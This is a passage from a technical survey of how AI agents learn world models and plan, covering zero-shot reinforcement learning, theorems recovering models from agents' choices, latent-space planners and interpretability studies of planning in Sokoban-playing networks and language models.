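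*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated G1 humanoid under changing wind and gravity. In familiar conditions, training across many settings raised the robot's tracking error from 117.2 to 132.7, and letting it infer the current setting from recent experience lowered the error to 121.5. In settings outside the training range, the error was 194.7 for an agent trained without such changes, 151.6 for one trained across many settings, and 145.9 for one that also inferred the setting. Inference removed most of the error that varied training had added in familiar conditions, but it lowered error only about half as much in unfamiliar ones.

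A change to the robot itself can have the same effect. Li and colleagues fixed a 4 kg weight to the real robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. With the original task vector, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. After they searched for a better vector, it stood for more than 15 seconds with the same network parameters. The policy family already contained a way to balance with the load, but finding it took extra trials and an extra reward for keeping the right foot off the ground.

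### Somebody still has to score the outcomes

The term "zero-shot" can make these agents sound more independent than they are. BFM-Zero's settings use rewards on 400,000 sampled states for each reward task. Those rewards are easy to compute when the reward is a formula for wrist height. If the goal were a well-run household, someone would first need a rule that could score hundreds of thousands of household situations.

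Grigsby and colleagues used a version that doesn't need these scores in advance. Their agent collects rewards and updates its task vector as it acts. It trained on 10,000 variations of a simulated walking body, with a reward only for walking forwards. In new bodies, it used the rewards it encountered to learn to walk backwards and to crouch, which a standard agent trained with the same reward failed to do. On a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, however, it failed on all five kinds of manipulation that the designers had held back from training. In both cases, the environment still gave the agent a reward at each step. An agent that had to infer its goal from a person's behaviour or a vague request would face a harder problem.

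### What competence at many goals implies

Designers build forward-backward agents to predict the future. They could instead train a network to turn goals directly into actions, without training it to predict anything. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy still determines a model of its environment.

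The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The A–B–C chain fails this last condition because the cart can't leave C. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise its actions.

The goals are built from simple conditions that must hold now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent may have to satisfy several conditions in order, and the number of conditions in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. That goal has a depth of 3.

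An agent with failure rate $\delta$ achieves every goal up to depth $n$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Let $P$ be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can compute an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

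$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound at depth 51 is $\sqrt{0.5/45}$, or about 0.105, so the estimate is between roughly 0.40 and 0.60. At depth 501, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/450}$, or about 0.033, so the estimate is between roughly 0.47 and 0.53.

The bound is less informative for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1%, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.021, roughly twice the probability itself, so an agent could meet the standard and still treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that imperfect agents may never learn some unlikely transitions, which matters a great deal if one of those transitions is a serious accident.

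### Reading the model from either-or goals

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and watching which one it pursues. Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on half of all pushes. The robot has to push the door 25 times, closing it again whenever it opens. It can succeed in either of two ways:

- Press a red button first, then have the door open at most $k$ times.
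- Press a blue button first, then have the door open more than $k$ times.

The robot can't control whether the door opens, so it can only pick the likelier outcome, and its first button press reveals its choice. A competent robot presses blue when $k$ is 0, because the door will almost certainly open at least once, and red when $k$ is 24. The value of $k$ at which it switches, divided by 25, estimates the probability that the door opens. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state produces a complete model. The 25 pushes correspond to a depth of 51, with one condition for the button and two for each push.

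In this example the estimate is much more accurate than the bound guarantees. With $k = 11$, blue succeeds about 65% of the time and red about 35%, so a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to press blue. With $k = 13$ the numbers are reversed and it has to press red. It can press either button only at $k = 12$, where the chances are equal. The estimate is therefore 12/25 or 13/25, which is within 0.02 of the true value.

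Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The result is encouraging, but the environment is very small compared with a kitchen.

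Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they can only partly observe. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent choosing a button by coin toss could do half as well as the best agent without revealing anything. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

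### Why this falls short of general planning

Richens and colleagues conclude that no one can build a general agent without facing the difficulty of learning how the world works. Their theorem doesn't rule out model-free training, because it applies to the finished policy, not the training method. Q-learning for many goals might produce a policy from which someone could reconstruct a list of transitions, even if the agent never stored one.

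Being able to reconstruct a model from an agent's choices doesn't mean that the agent uses one to plan, as Richens and colleagues note. Cifuentes points out that after the first button, an agent in a partly visible environment can achieve the best possible odds on the proof's goals by moving mostly at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually reach the right state. It only needs to judge which of two outcomes is more likely. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. The result can also fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state, because an agent that sees the same thing everywhere can be optimal for such goals without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

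Agents with only immediate goals don't need a model. Suppose a robot has to make a light come on with its next action, and it can pull either of two levers. It should pull the left one whether the left and right levers work 90% and 60% of the time or 20% and 10% of the time, so we can't infer from its choice how often either one works. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind put no useful limit on any individual transition probability. In their framework, an agent needs a model only when its goals involve several steps.

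The theorem also leaves open where goals come from. Its environment has no reward function, and the agent receives each goal as an input, written in terms of states and actions. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot has to repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. With a good model, the robot can work out which option is more likely to succeed. The same model would be just as useful if the goal were to keep the machine broken, so the model can't be what makes the robot choose to repair it.

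## Planning with a learned model of what happens next

A designer who wants to plan with a predictive model has to add a way to score the futures it predicts. In several recent systems, the user supplies an image of the desired end state, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome resembles that image. These systems learn the model first and compute the choices from it, whereas Richens and colleagues recovered a model from an agent's choices.

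### From two images to an action

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small planner of this kind. It has two neural networks. The encoder turns a camera image into a list of 192 numbers, called the image's *latent*. The predictor predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. Together the networks have about 15 million parameters and train in a few hours on a single graphics processor, using recorded images and actions but no rewards.

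In one of the test tasks, PushT, the agent has to push a block into a target position. The planner works as follows:

1. It encodes the current image as $z_1$ and the goal image as $z_g$.
2. It draws a large number of random action sequences.
3. For each sequence, it runs the predictor one step at a time until it has a predicted final latent, $\hat z_H$.
4. It gives each sequence a cost, which is the squared distance between the predicted final latent and the goal latent:

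$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

5. It keeps the cheapest sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats the prediction and scoring.
6. It carries out the first action or first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new image and starts again.

Suppose each latent had only two numbers and the goal were (3, 4). A plan predicted to end at (3, 3) has a squared distance from the goal of 0 + 1 = 1, and one predicted to end at (1, 4) has a squared distance of 4 + 0 = 4, so the planner prefers the first. Gao and Xu (2026) use the same search in *Fast LeWorldModel*, with 300 sequences per round, and keep 30 from each round. Each sequence covers 25 basic movements.

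Training makes the predicted latent match the encoding of the next real image. If the encoder gives every image the same latent, the prediction is always right but useless. Maes and colleagues prevent this *collapse* with a penalty that keeps the latents spread out. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) removed the penalty in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*. The highest planning cost in a set of random plans was then only 1.005 times the lowest, compared with 3 to 30 times before. Because the costs barely distinguished the plans, success at pushing the block fell from 49.3% to 2.0%.

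The goal images in these tests come from recordings, a fixed number of steps after the starting image. Every goal is therefore reachable, and every goal image resembles the training data. Outside such tests, someone has to produce the image, and some goals, such as paying bills on time, can't be shown in one.

### LeCun's case for learning to predict first

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and co-wrote "LeWorldModel", has argued for years that the route to general agents is to combine prediction learned from observation with a planner and a cost function. Part of his argument is that prediction provides more information to learn from than rewards or labels do. In his 2017 slides, *A Path to AI*, he estimates that a reward provides a few bits per trial, a human label 10 to 10,000 bits, and the prediction of future video frames millions of bits, though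 he warns that the bits from video prediction are unreliable. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that the brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and a life lasts about $10^9$ seconds, which is $10^5$ synapses per second of life. Hinton thinks only the senses could supply enough information to set them.

The other part of the argument is that an agent with a model can try things out before it acts. LeCun credits this idea to Sutton's Dyna, the architecture behind the maze agent Dyna-Q. He adds that model-free reinforcement learning works in games but "doesn't really work in the real world". That claim now looks wrong, since BFM-Zero's policy controlled a physical robot without any search, although it had learned in simulation.

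LeCun turned the argument into a design with six modules in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Perception estimates the state of the world, and the world model predicts future states. The cost module computes what LeCun (2023) calls "discomfort", and the actor looks for the sequence of actions with the least discomfort. A short-term memory stores states with their costs. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand, and according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* this includes the cost. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that everything in the design is a trained network except the actor and the "intrinsic" part of the cost.

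LeCun contrasts behaviour driven by intrinsic objectives with behaviour driven by external rewards, in a passage from the position paper that Wollowski (2024) quotes in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The contrast matters less for vague goals than it seems to, because the objectives are costs, and a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Using costs doesn't help if nobody can write a reward for a well-run household. LeCun's design does reduce how much the agent has to learn from the score. A Q-learning agent learns everything it knows from the reward, whereas an agent in LeCun's design has already learned how the world works and needs the score only to rank the futures that its model predicts.

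The number of bits also matters less than it seems to, because most of the information in a video of a street is about leaves, clouds and shadows, while the few bits in a reward all concern the task. Predicting latents instead of pixels is meant to help, since the encoder can drop unpredictable details, but it may still keep predictable ones that are irrelevant to the task, such as a shadow.

### Where planning won and where it lost

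Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, tested part of this case. LeCun is again one of the authors. They compared a latent planner, PLDM, with five model-free methods on 23 datasets of recorded movement, none of which contained rewards. PLDM adds up the distance to the goal over every predicted step, so it prefers plans that get close early:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert \hat z_t - z_g \rVert$$

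It makes a new plan after every action.

Most of the datasets came from a simple two-room world, seen from above in 64 × 64 pixel images. A dot had to go through the only door and reach a point in the other room within 200 steps. Sobal and colleagues first gave each method 3 million good-quality recorded steps. They then repeated the test with recordings in which the dot never went through the door, although it had done so in about 35% of the original recordings.

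| Method | How it chooses actions | Success with good data | Success with no recordings through the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILP | learns latents whose distances match the number of steps between states, and a policy for moving in any direction through them | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HIQL | one policy picks subgoals and another reaches them | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | learns values for each goal | 93.6% | 22.0% |
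| CRL | learns which states tend to lead to which goals | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | copies the recorded actions | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | plans with a learned model | 79.6% | 34.4% |

With good data, PLDM came last, behind even the method that just copies the recorded moves. Sobal and colleagues suspect this is because PLDM learns only how the dot moves, so it gains little from recordings of the dot moving well. That becomes an advantage when the dot in the recordings wanders at random and rarely gets far from where it started. With such data, PLDM and HILP held up better than the other methods. PLDM also needed the least data, reaching a success rate of almost 50% with a few thousand recorded steps.

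The planner did best when the test differed from the training. In one experiment, the dot had to escape from a pursuer instead of reaching a place. Sobal and colleagues adapted PLDM without retraining it, by reversing the sign of the cost so that the planner maximised its distance from the pursuer. They made the equivalent change to HILP, but PLDM escaped more effectively. They couldn't test the other four methods, because those accept only goals to reach.

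In another experiment, the methods were trained on random movement in 5 to 40 mazes and then tested in mazes with new layouts. PLDM handled new layouts after training on only five mazes, and the others failed. All six methods could reach 100% success in a single fixed maze, so the difficulty lay in the change of layout.

This is good evidence that a planner can reuse what it has learned in a new layout, and even for an opposite goal. It is weaker evidence that planning is the only way to combine old experience into new routes, since HILP got through the door every time without planning, while PLDM, which plans, did so about a third of the time. The difference may come from how each method measures distance. Two points on either side of a wall look close together in the image but are many steps apart, and of the two methods, only HILP is trained to make latent distances match the number of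 steps.

The planner was also about 100 times slower to evaluate than the model-free methods. Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results carry over to more complex settings such as physical robots.

### Errors that add up, and errors that the search finds

A latent planner feeds each prediction back into the predictor to get the next one, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Suppose every step has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent. A 50-step prediction is then right with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. At 95% per step, it is right about 8% of the time. For the whole prediction to be right 90% of the time, each step would need to be right about 99.8% of the time.

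In practice, a model's prediction errors are rarely independent. A wrong prediction can put the model in a situation unlike its training data, which makes the next error more likely. Errors matter less in some systems. For example, a marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom even if the model gets its path wrong.

Gao and Xu measured how LeWorldModel's prediction error grew over 50 movements, which the model covers in ten predictions of five movements each. After about 20 movements, its predictions drifted visibly from the real recordings. Their own version predicts the result of one to five blocks of five movements directly from the present image, without feeding predictions back in. Its error was lower at every point on all four tasks and grew more slowly. Average success rose from 85.8% to 90.5%, and planning time fell by about half. A repeat with seven random seeds gave lower success rates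 but a similar gain, from 81.2% to 85.7%.

The fix isn't obvious, because other attempts made the results worse. Making the original model jump 25 movements at once lowered average success to 71.0%. Training it to be accurate over several chained predictions lowered success to 79.0%, even though that seems like the right approach.

Planning again after every few actions limits how much prediction errors build up, because a new image replaces the predicted state. This works well if the planner can correct a mistake later, but it doesn't help much if the first move commits the agent to one of two corridors and the difference between them appears 200 steps later. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only over short horizons, and they suggest addressing this by planning at several levels of detail.

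Searching also favors plans that the model overrates. An error that makes a good plan look bad usually does little harm, because the planner has others nearly as good, but an error that makes a bad plan look good leads the planner to choose it. Suppose many plans are equally good, and the model's scores for them have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will look about 1.5 better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 will look about 3.2 better. A more thorough search can therefore lead to a worse choice, especially when each round draws new plans that resemble the best-looking plans from the last.

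One defence against model errors is to penalise plans for which the model makes inconsistent predictions. Gao and Xu predict the end of each plan both directly and by way of an intermediate point, and add the squared difference between the two predictions to the cost. This raised average success from 90.5% to 92.0%, but it can't detect an error that both predictions share.

### Accurate models that rank plans badly

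In 2020, Nathan Lambert and colleagues showed that making a model's predictions more accurate, the usual remedy for a bad model, can fail to improve the actions chosen with it. They called this problem *objective mismatch*, because developers train the model to predict the next state but use it to choose actions. Lambert's team found that a model's accuracy in predicting the next step was an unreliable guide to how well a controller performed with it. They also altered a model of a cart balancing a pole so that the controller did worse while the model's predictions scored about as well as before. An average score over all recorded situations can hide errors in the few that decide the outcome.

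Wang and colleagues found a related problem in latent planners. The search depends only on the order in which the cost ranks the plans, so they asked when the latent cost ranks plans correctly. Let $c$ be a plan's real cost, meaning the true distance between where it ends and the goal. The encoder may stretch some distances more than others, by factors between $\mu$ and $L$, and the prediction of the final latent may be off by up to $\epsilon$. The latent distance then lies between $\mu c - \epsilon$ and $Lc + \epsilon$. A plan with real cost $c_1$ is certain to rank ahead of a worse one with real cost $c_2$ if

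$$\mu c_2 > L c_1 + 2\epsilon.$$

When $\mu = 1$, $L = 1.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, a better plan with a real cost of 2 is guaranteed to rank first only if the worse plan's real cost exceeds 4. With perfect prediction, $\epsilon$ is 0, but the worse plan's cost must still exceed 3. A planner can therefore choose the wrong plan even when the model predicts perfectly, because the model's latents distort distances.

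To measure this, Wang and colleagues took 30 pairs of starting and goal images from the block-pushing task and drew 64 random plans for each. They ranked the plans once by latent cost and once by what happened in the simulator. For LeWorldModel, the rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 means the two orders agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

A separate test measured the correlation as the search narrowed. For LeWorldModel, it was 0.40 among the initial random plans, 0.23 halfway through and 0.04 among the final 30. The model could separate hopeless plans from promising ones, but its ranking of the final 30 was close to random. This is partly because those plans are similar, so the inequality above rarely holds for them.

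Their remedy adds two tasks to the training. In one, a small extra network predicts which action led from one latent to the next. In the other, a second one predicts what the recorded demonstrator did from the current latent and the goal latent. Developers discard both networks after training, so the planner itself doesn't change.

After one pass through the data, the success rate at pushing the block was 92.7%, compared with 49.3% for the original model. Simple tests of what information the latents contained gave nearly identical scores for the two models, but the extra training made the distances between latents more useful to the planner.

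The rank correlation doesn't explain the whole gain. Training with only the first exercise raised the correlation to 0.42 and success to 64.0%. Adding the second exercise barely changed the correlation (0.41) but raised success to 92.7%. Most of the advantage disappeared with longer training. After ten passes, the new model succeeded 98.7% of the time, against a published 96% for LeWorldModel. Wang and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

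Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, studied the same family of models and also concluded that latents should preserve the effects of actions. They compared two predictors of planning success across many trained models on a task with a robot arm and a cube. Low prediction error had a rank correlation of 0.50 with planning success, while the correlation was 0.81 for how easily a fresh network could recover the action from two successive real latents.

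They then trained two versions of the model to make actions recoverable. The first version used latents of real images and raised success on the cube task from 74% to 84%, while the second used the model's own predicted latents and raised it only to 78%. The predictor receives the action as an input, so it can leave a trace of the action in its output that has no counterpart in real images. A network that had learned to read actions from the predictions then failed on real transitions. On the two easier tasks, though, the second version did at least as well as the first.

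The table compares the results. Two-Room is the world with one door, Reacher is a two-joint arm that has to reach a pose, and DINO-WM is a planner that uses a ready-made image encoder.

| Success rate (%) | Two-Room | Reacher | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0 | 10 | 2 | 48 |
| PLDM | 97 | 78 | 78 | 65 |
| DINO-WM | 100 | 79 | 74 | 86 |
| LeWorldModel | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 |
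| Gao and Xu's version | 98 | 88 | 96 | 80 |
| Wang and colleagues' version | 96 | 87.3 | 98.7 | 80.7 |
| Chen and colleagues' version (real latents) | 92 | not tested | 100 | 84 |

The remedies clearly help, but the cube scores are less impressive than they look because the random baseline already succeeds about half the time. Making actions recoverable isn't sufficient, since PLDM's training included an exercise for this from the start and PLDM still has the lowest cube score of any planner. All these tasks are short and simulated, and each has a goal that can be shown in one image.

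### Building the reward into the model

Another way to remove the mismatch is to train the model to predict what the search uses. In 2020, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that isn't given the rules of the game. Its model is trained to predict the reward, the value of the position and the promising moves, rather than the next board or screen. A tree search uses those predictions to choose a move. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and also played Atari games well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the term *value-aware* for training that aims to preserve values instead of every detail of the next observation.

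Zhu points out that a model only has to capture what is relevant to its purpose. In MuZero, the reward defines that purpose, which makes the model efficient for one task and unreliable for others. If the reward never depends on the colour of a block, nothing in training teaches the model to distinguish red blocks from blue ones, and searching with that model won't find the red block if a later task requires it. A model trained to predict observations uses capacity on detail that is irrelevant to the current task, but some of that detail may matter for the next goal.

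In the Dreamer series, the model predicts both what the agent will observe and the rewards. The agent trains its policy inside the model ahead of time, which makes this background planning, as in Dyna-Q. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) that the third version beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks using the same settings.

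The latest version, Dreamer 4, learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested whether it could obtain a diamond, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In 1,000 one-hour games, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on a pretrained vision-language model and trained to copy the recorded players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice inside Dreamer 4's learned model helped most with the hardest items.

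A policy can exploit a model's mistakes just as a search can, so the design includes several precautions. The predictor was trained on ordinary stretches of play, because recordings chosen for their success would have made its predictions too optimistic. The task description can influence the predictions only through the agent's actions. A penalty discourages the policy from straying far from what the recorded players did. This keeps the policy in situations similar to the model's training data, but limits how original its plans can be.

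Dreamer 4 provides some of the best support for LeCun's view that an agent can learn most of what it needs by watching. The model was given the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video. On one measure of video accuracy, this gave 85% of the benefit of including all the actions, and on another it gave 100%. The model also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two regions of the game where it was trained on video without actions.

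However, Hafner and colleagues chose the agent's goals and their order. They defined 20 tasks, such as collecting a particular material, and used event records in the data to mark when a player had completed one. These marks were the rewards the agent used to learn each task. During the test, a fixed list of prompts took the agent from one task to the next until it reached the diamond.

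## Planning inside networks that were given no planner

In MuZero and LeWorldModel, programmers wrote a search procedure and trained a model for it to use. A network trained only to pick moves is given neither, yet some of these networks play as though they plan. They may have learned to plan or learned many rules of thumb that suit the training problems. Either could produce high scores, so researchers have started to examine the numbers inside the networks.

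### What would count as evidence

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. The agent needn't have a separate world model. Planning of this kind should be detectable in three ways:

- An observer can read the agent's future actions from its internal state.
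- Altering that internal state alters the later actions to match.
- The agent does better when it has more time to compute before acting.

No single test is enough to show that a network plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its future output is easy to predict, but counting in twos takes no planning. A network can also contain information that it never uses, so researchers have to alter the information and see whether the behaviour changes. Extra computation could help for reasons other than planning, such as a more accurate reading of the board.

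### Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 playing area.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describe their reward function in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The network loses 0.1 for each step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking one off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. Solving a four-box level in 30 steps without taking any box off a target therefore gives a total reward of 4 + 10 − 3 = 11.

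Both teams studied DRC, a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and its memory carries over to the next move. The training is model-free, so nobody supplies a world model or a search procedure. Even so, Bush and colleagues report that DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban.

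### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of directions attached to squares. For each square, they asked which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and from which direction the agent would next step onto it.

The team looked for the answers with *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers. A probe has five lists of 32 weights, one each for up, down, left, right and never. It multiplies a square's 32 numbers by each list, adds up the products, and picks the answer with the highest total. A probe with only 160 weights can't solve a Sokoban level by itself. Probes that read the network's internal numbers did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the network must have computed much of the information. When the team drew the predicted directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed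 connected routes from boxes to targets, although one was sometimes missing.

To find out whether the agent used these directions, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction of movement at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

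| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights show how often a disturbance alone has the same effect. They worked surprisingly often, though their success rate varied widely between sets. The probe weights worked much more often in every layer.

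To test the effect of thinking time, the team made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through the layers. The directions the probes read became more accurate over these passes. Among versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those with more readable plans tended to gain more from the extra time, so readable plans and the ability to use extra time developed together.

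The probes also suggested how the network forms a plan. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which resembles a known method called *bidirectional search*. In some levels, an obvious but blocked route appeared first and was then replaced by a longer one that worked. These observations are examples rather than measurements.

### Plans that reach fifty steps ahead

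Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar network on much harder levels. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90% of the moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the plan was harder than in Bush's purpose-built levels. Attempts to redirect a box in a chosen direction worked 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if success meant that any of the three other directions worked without causing an obvious dead end. The rates for the agent's own movements were only 7.1% and 20.7%, so the plan seems to be mainly about boxes.

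Giving the agent six extra thinking steps at the start raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7 percentage points. In the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the agent would otherwise have put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

The agent also sometimes walked in a circle and came back to the same square without touching a box, even though every step cost 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that training had favoured this pacing because it gave the network time to improve its plan. Several results support them:

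- Most of the circles began in the first five steps of a level, when a mistake can be most costly.
- The accuracy of the plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during a circle, compared with 0.60 at similar times outside one.
- Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the team retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower cost, standing still replaced much of the walking.

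The network normally accepts only boards of one size. To test it on larger ones, the team replaced its final stage with probes that read the next move from the layers beneath. Without further training, this version solved 221 of 486 puzzles (45%) within the original size, 38 of 203 (19%) with one longer side, and 64 of 484 (13%) with both sides longer. Some of the solved puzzles had three to four times the original area and number of boxes. The network had clearly learned something that worked beyond its training levels, but it was much less reliable on larger boards. It also failed on simple zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 × 16, no matter how much computation time it had.

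### How the network builds a route

The 2024 study found no sign that the network compared complete plans by their value, and the researchers concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search in that sense. Their follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found a mechanism that does something similar. Tracing the network's weights showed that certain numbers on each square directly represent future moves in a particular direction.

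Suppose a box is in a corridor a few squares to the left of its target. The "push right" number becomes high at the box and next to the target. On each pass, the network's weights extend a line of high numbers by a few squares from each end, until the two lines meet. If the route runs into a wall, a negative number appears there and spreads back along the line, erasing it. When there are two possible routes for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

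The weights that extend the line encode where a move to the right leads, so the network has learned part of a transition model even though its training was model-free. Richens and colleagues had proved that one could recover a model from the choices of a sufficiently general agent. In this network, researchers found parts of a model in the weights themselves and saw the network use them. Multiplying the line-extending weights by 1.4 also let the network solve a 40 × 40 level.

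The network also learned a way of choosing routes that differs slightly from its reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the numbers that represent a route don't shrink as the route gets longer. The agent usually chooses shorter routes only because their two ends meet sooner, and the team was able to use this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

This is the most detailed evidence that model-free reinforcement learning can produce planning, but it comes from one fully specified game. The FAR.AI network trained on 900,000 levels with the same rules and goal, and it encodes its plan as pushes on a grid. It has no input for specifying a different goal, such as leaving one box where it is. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network playing Sokoban, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan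 in a generic environment.

### Whether predicting the next word teaches lookahead

Language models train on a broader task than Sokoban, but it isn't obvious that this task rewards planning. They are usually trained by *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each token of a text from the correct earlier tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argued in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to look ahead.

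Their example was a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central start. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to output the path. Take a star with three arms:

- 7 → 2 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8
- 7 → 3 → 6 → 0

If the goal is 8, the answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. The only real decision is the move from 7 to 5. Working backwards makes it easy, since 8 comes after 1, 1 after 5, and 5 after 7.

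During training, though, the model is given the 5 when it has to predict the 1, so it can ignore the goal and just find the connection that begins with 5. It can predict the 8 the same way. Once the model has learned this shortcut, the first move is the only token left that could teach it to work backwards. That token gives very little guidance, because the prediction is right only if every backward step is right. With ten possible operations for each of five steps, the model would have to find one combination out of 100,000.

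The experiments matched the argument. Models trained on 200,000 examples fitted them perfectly, but on new graphs with $d$ arms they were right about $1/d$ of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whatever the goal was. Training on the path in reverse order greatly improved the results, and even models trained from scratch could solve the task. Hiding the correct answers and making the model predict the whole path at once worked on some of the easier graphs.

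In the star graph, the model never learns the plan. The more common complaint is about a different problem, that small errors add up over a long text, as they do over a latent planner's chained predictions. A model whose errors add up may still have learned a good plan, and a program that checked its work could help it recover.

Later work has narrowed the conclusion. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that small changes make the task learnable with ordinary next-token training. One such change is to hide some of the earlier answer tokens. If the 5 is hidden when the model has to predict the 1, the model can't look up a connection from 5, but it can take one step back from the goal. That is an easier version of what the first move requires, so the model can learn the procedure in stages. But the method struggled as graphs grew, even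 though the largest had only five arms.

Changing what the model predicts can help too. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports perfect accuracy on a star graph with five arms and a path length of five for a model also trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens. Models failed on the same graph when trained to predict several upcoming tokens exactly.

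The largest improvement came from storing the graph in the model's weights. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the individual connections of one very large star-shaped graph until they had memorised it. The models also practised complete paths to some of the endpoints, and could then find paths to other endpoints that they had never seen in full. Their internal representations placed nodes on the same path close together, which made finding a path more like heading towards a landmark than following a long chain of lookups. Nagarajan is an author of both papers. Next-token training can hide the need for lookahead, depending on how the problem is presented to the model.

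### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Looking ahead helps a language model write rhyming poetry, because a line has to make sense and end in a rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line.

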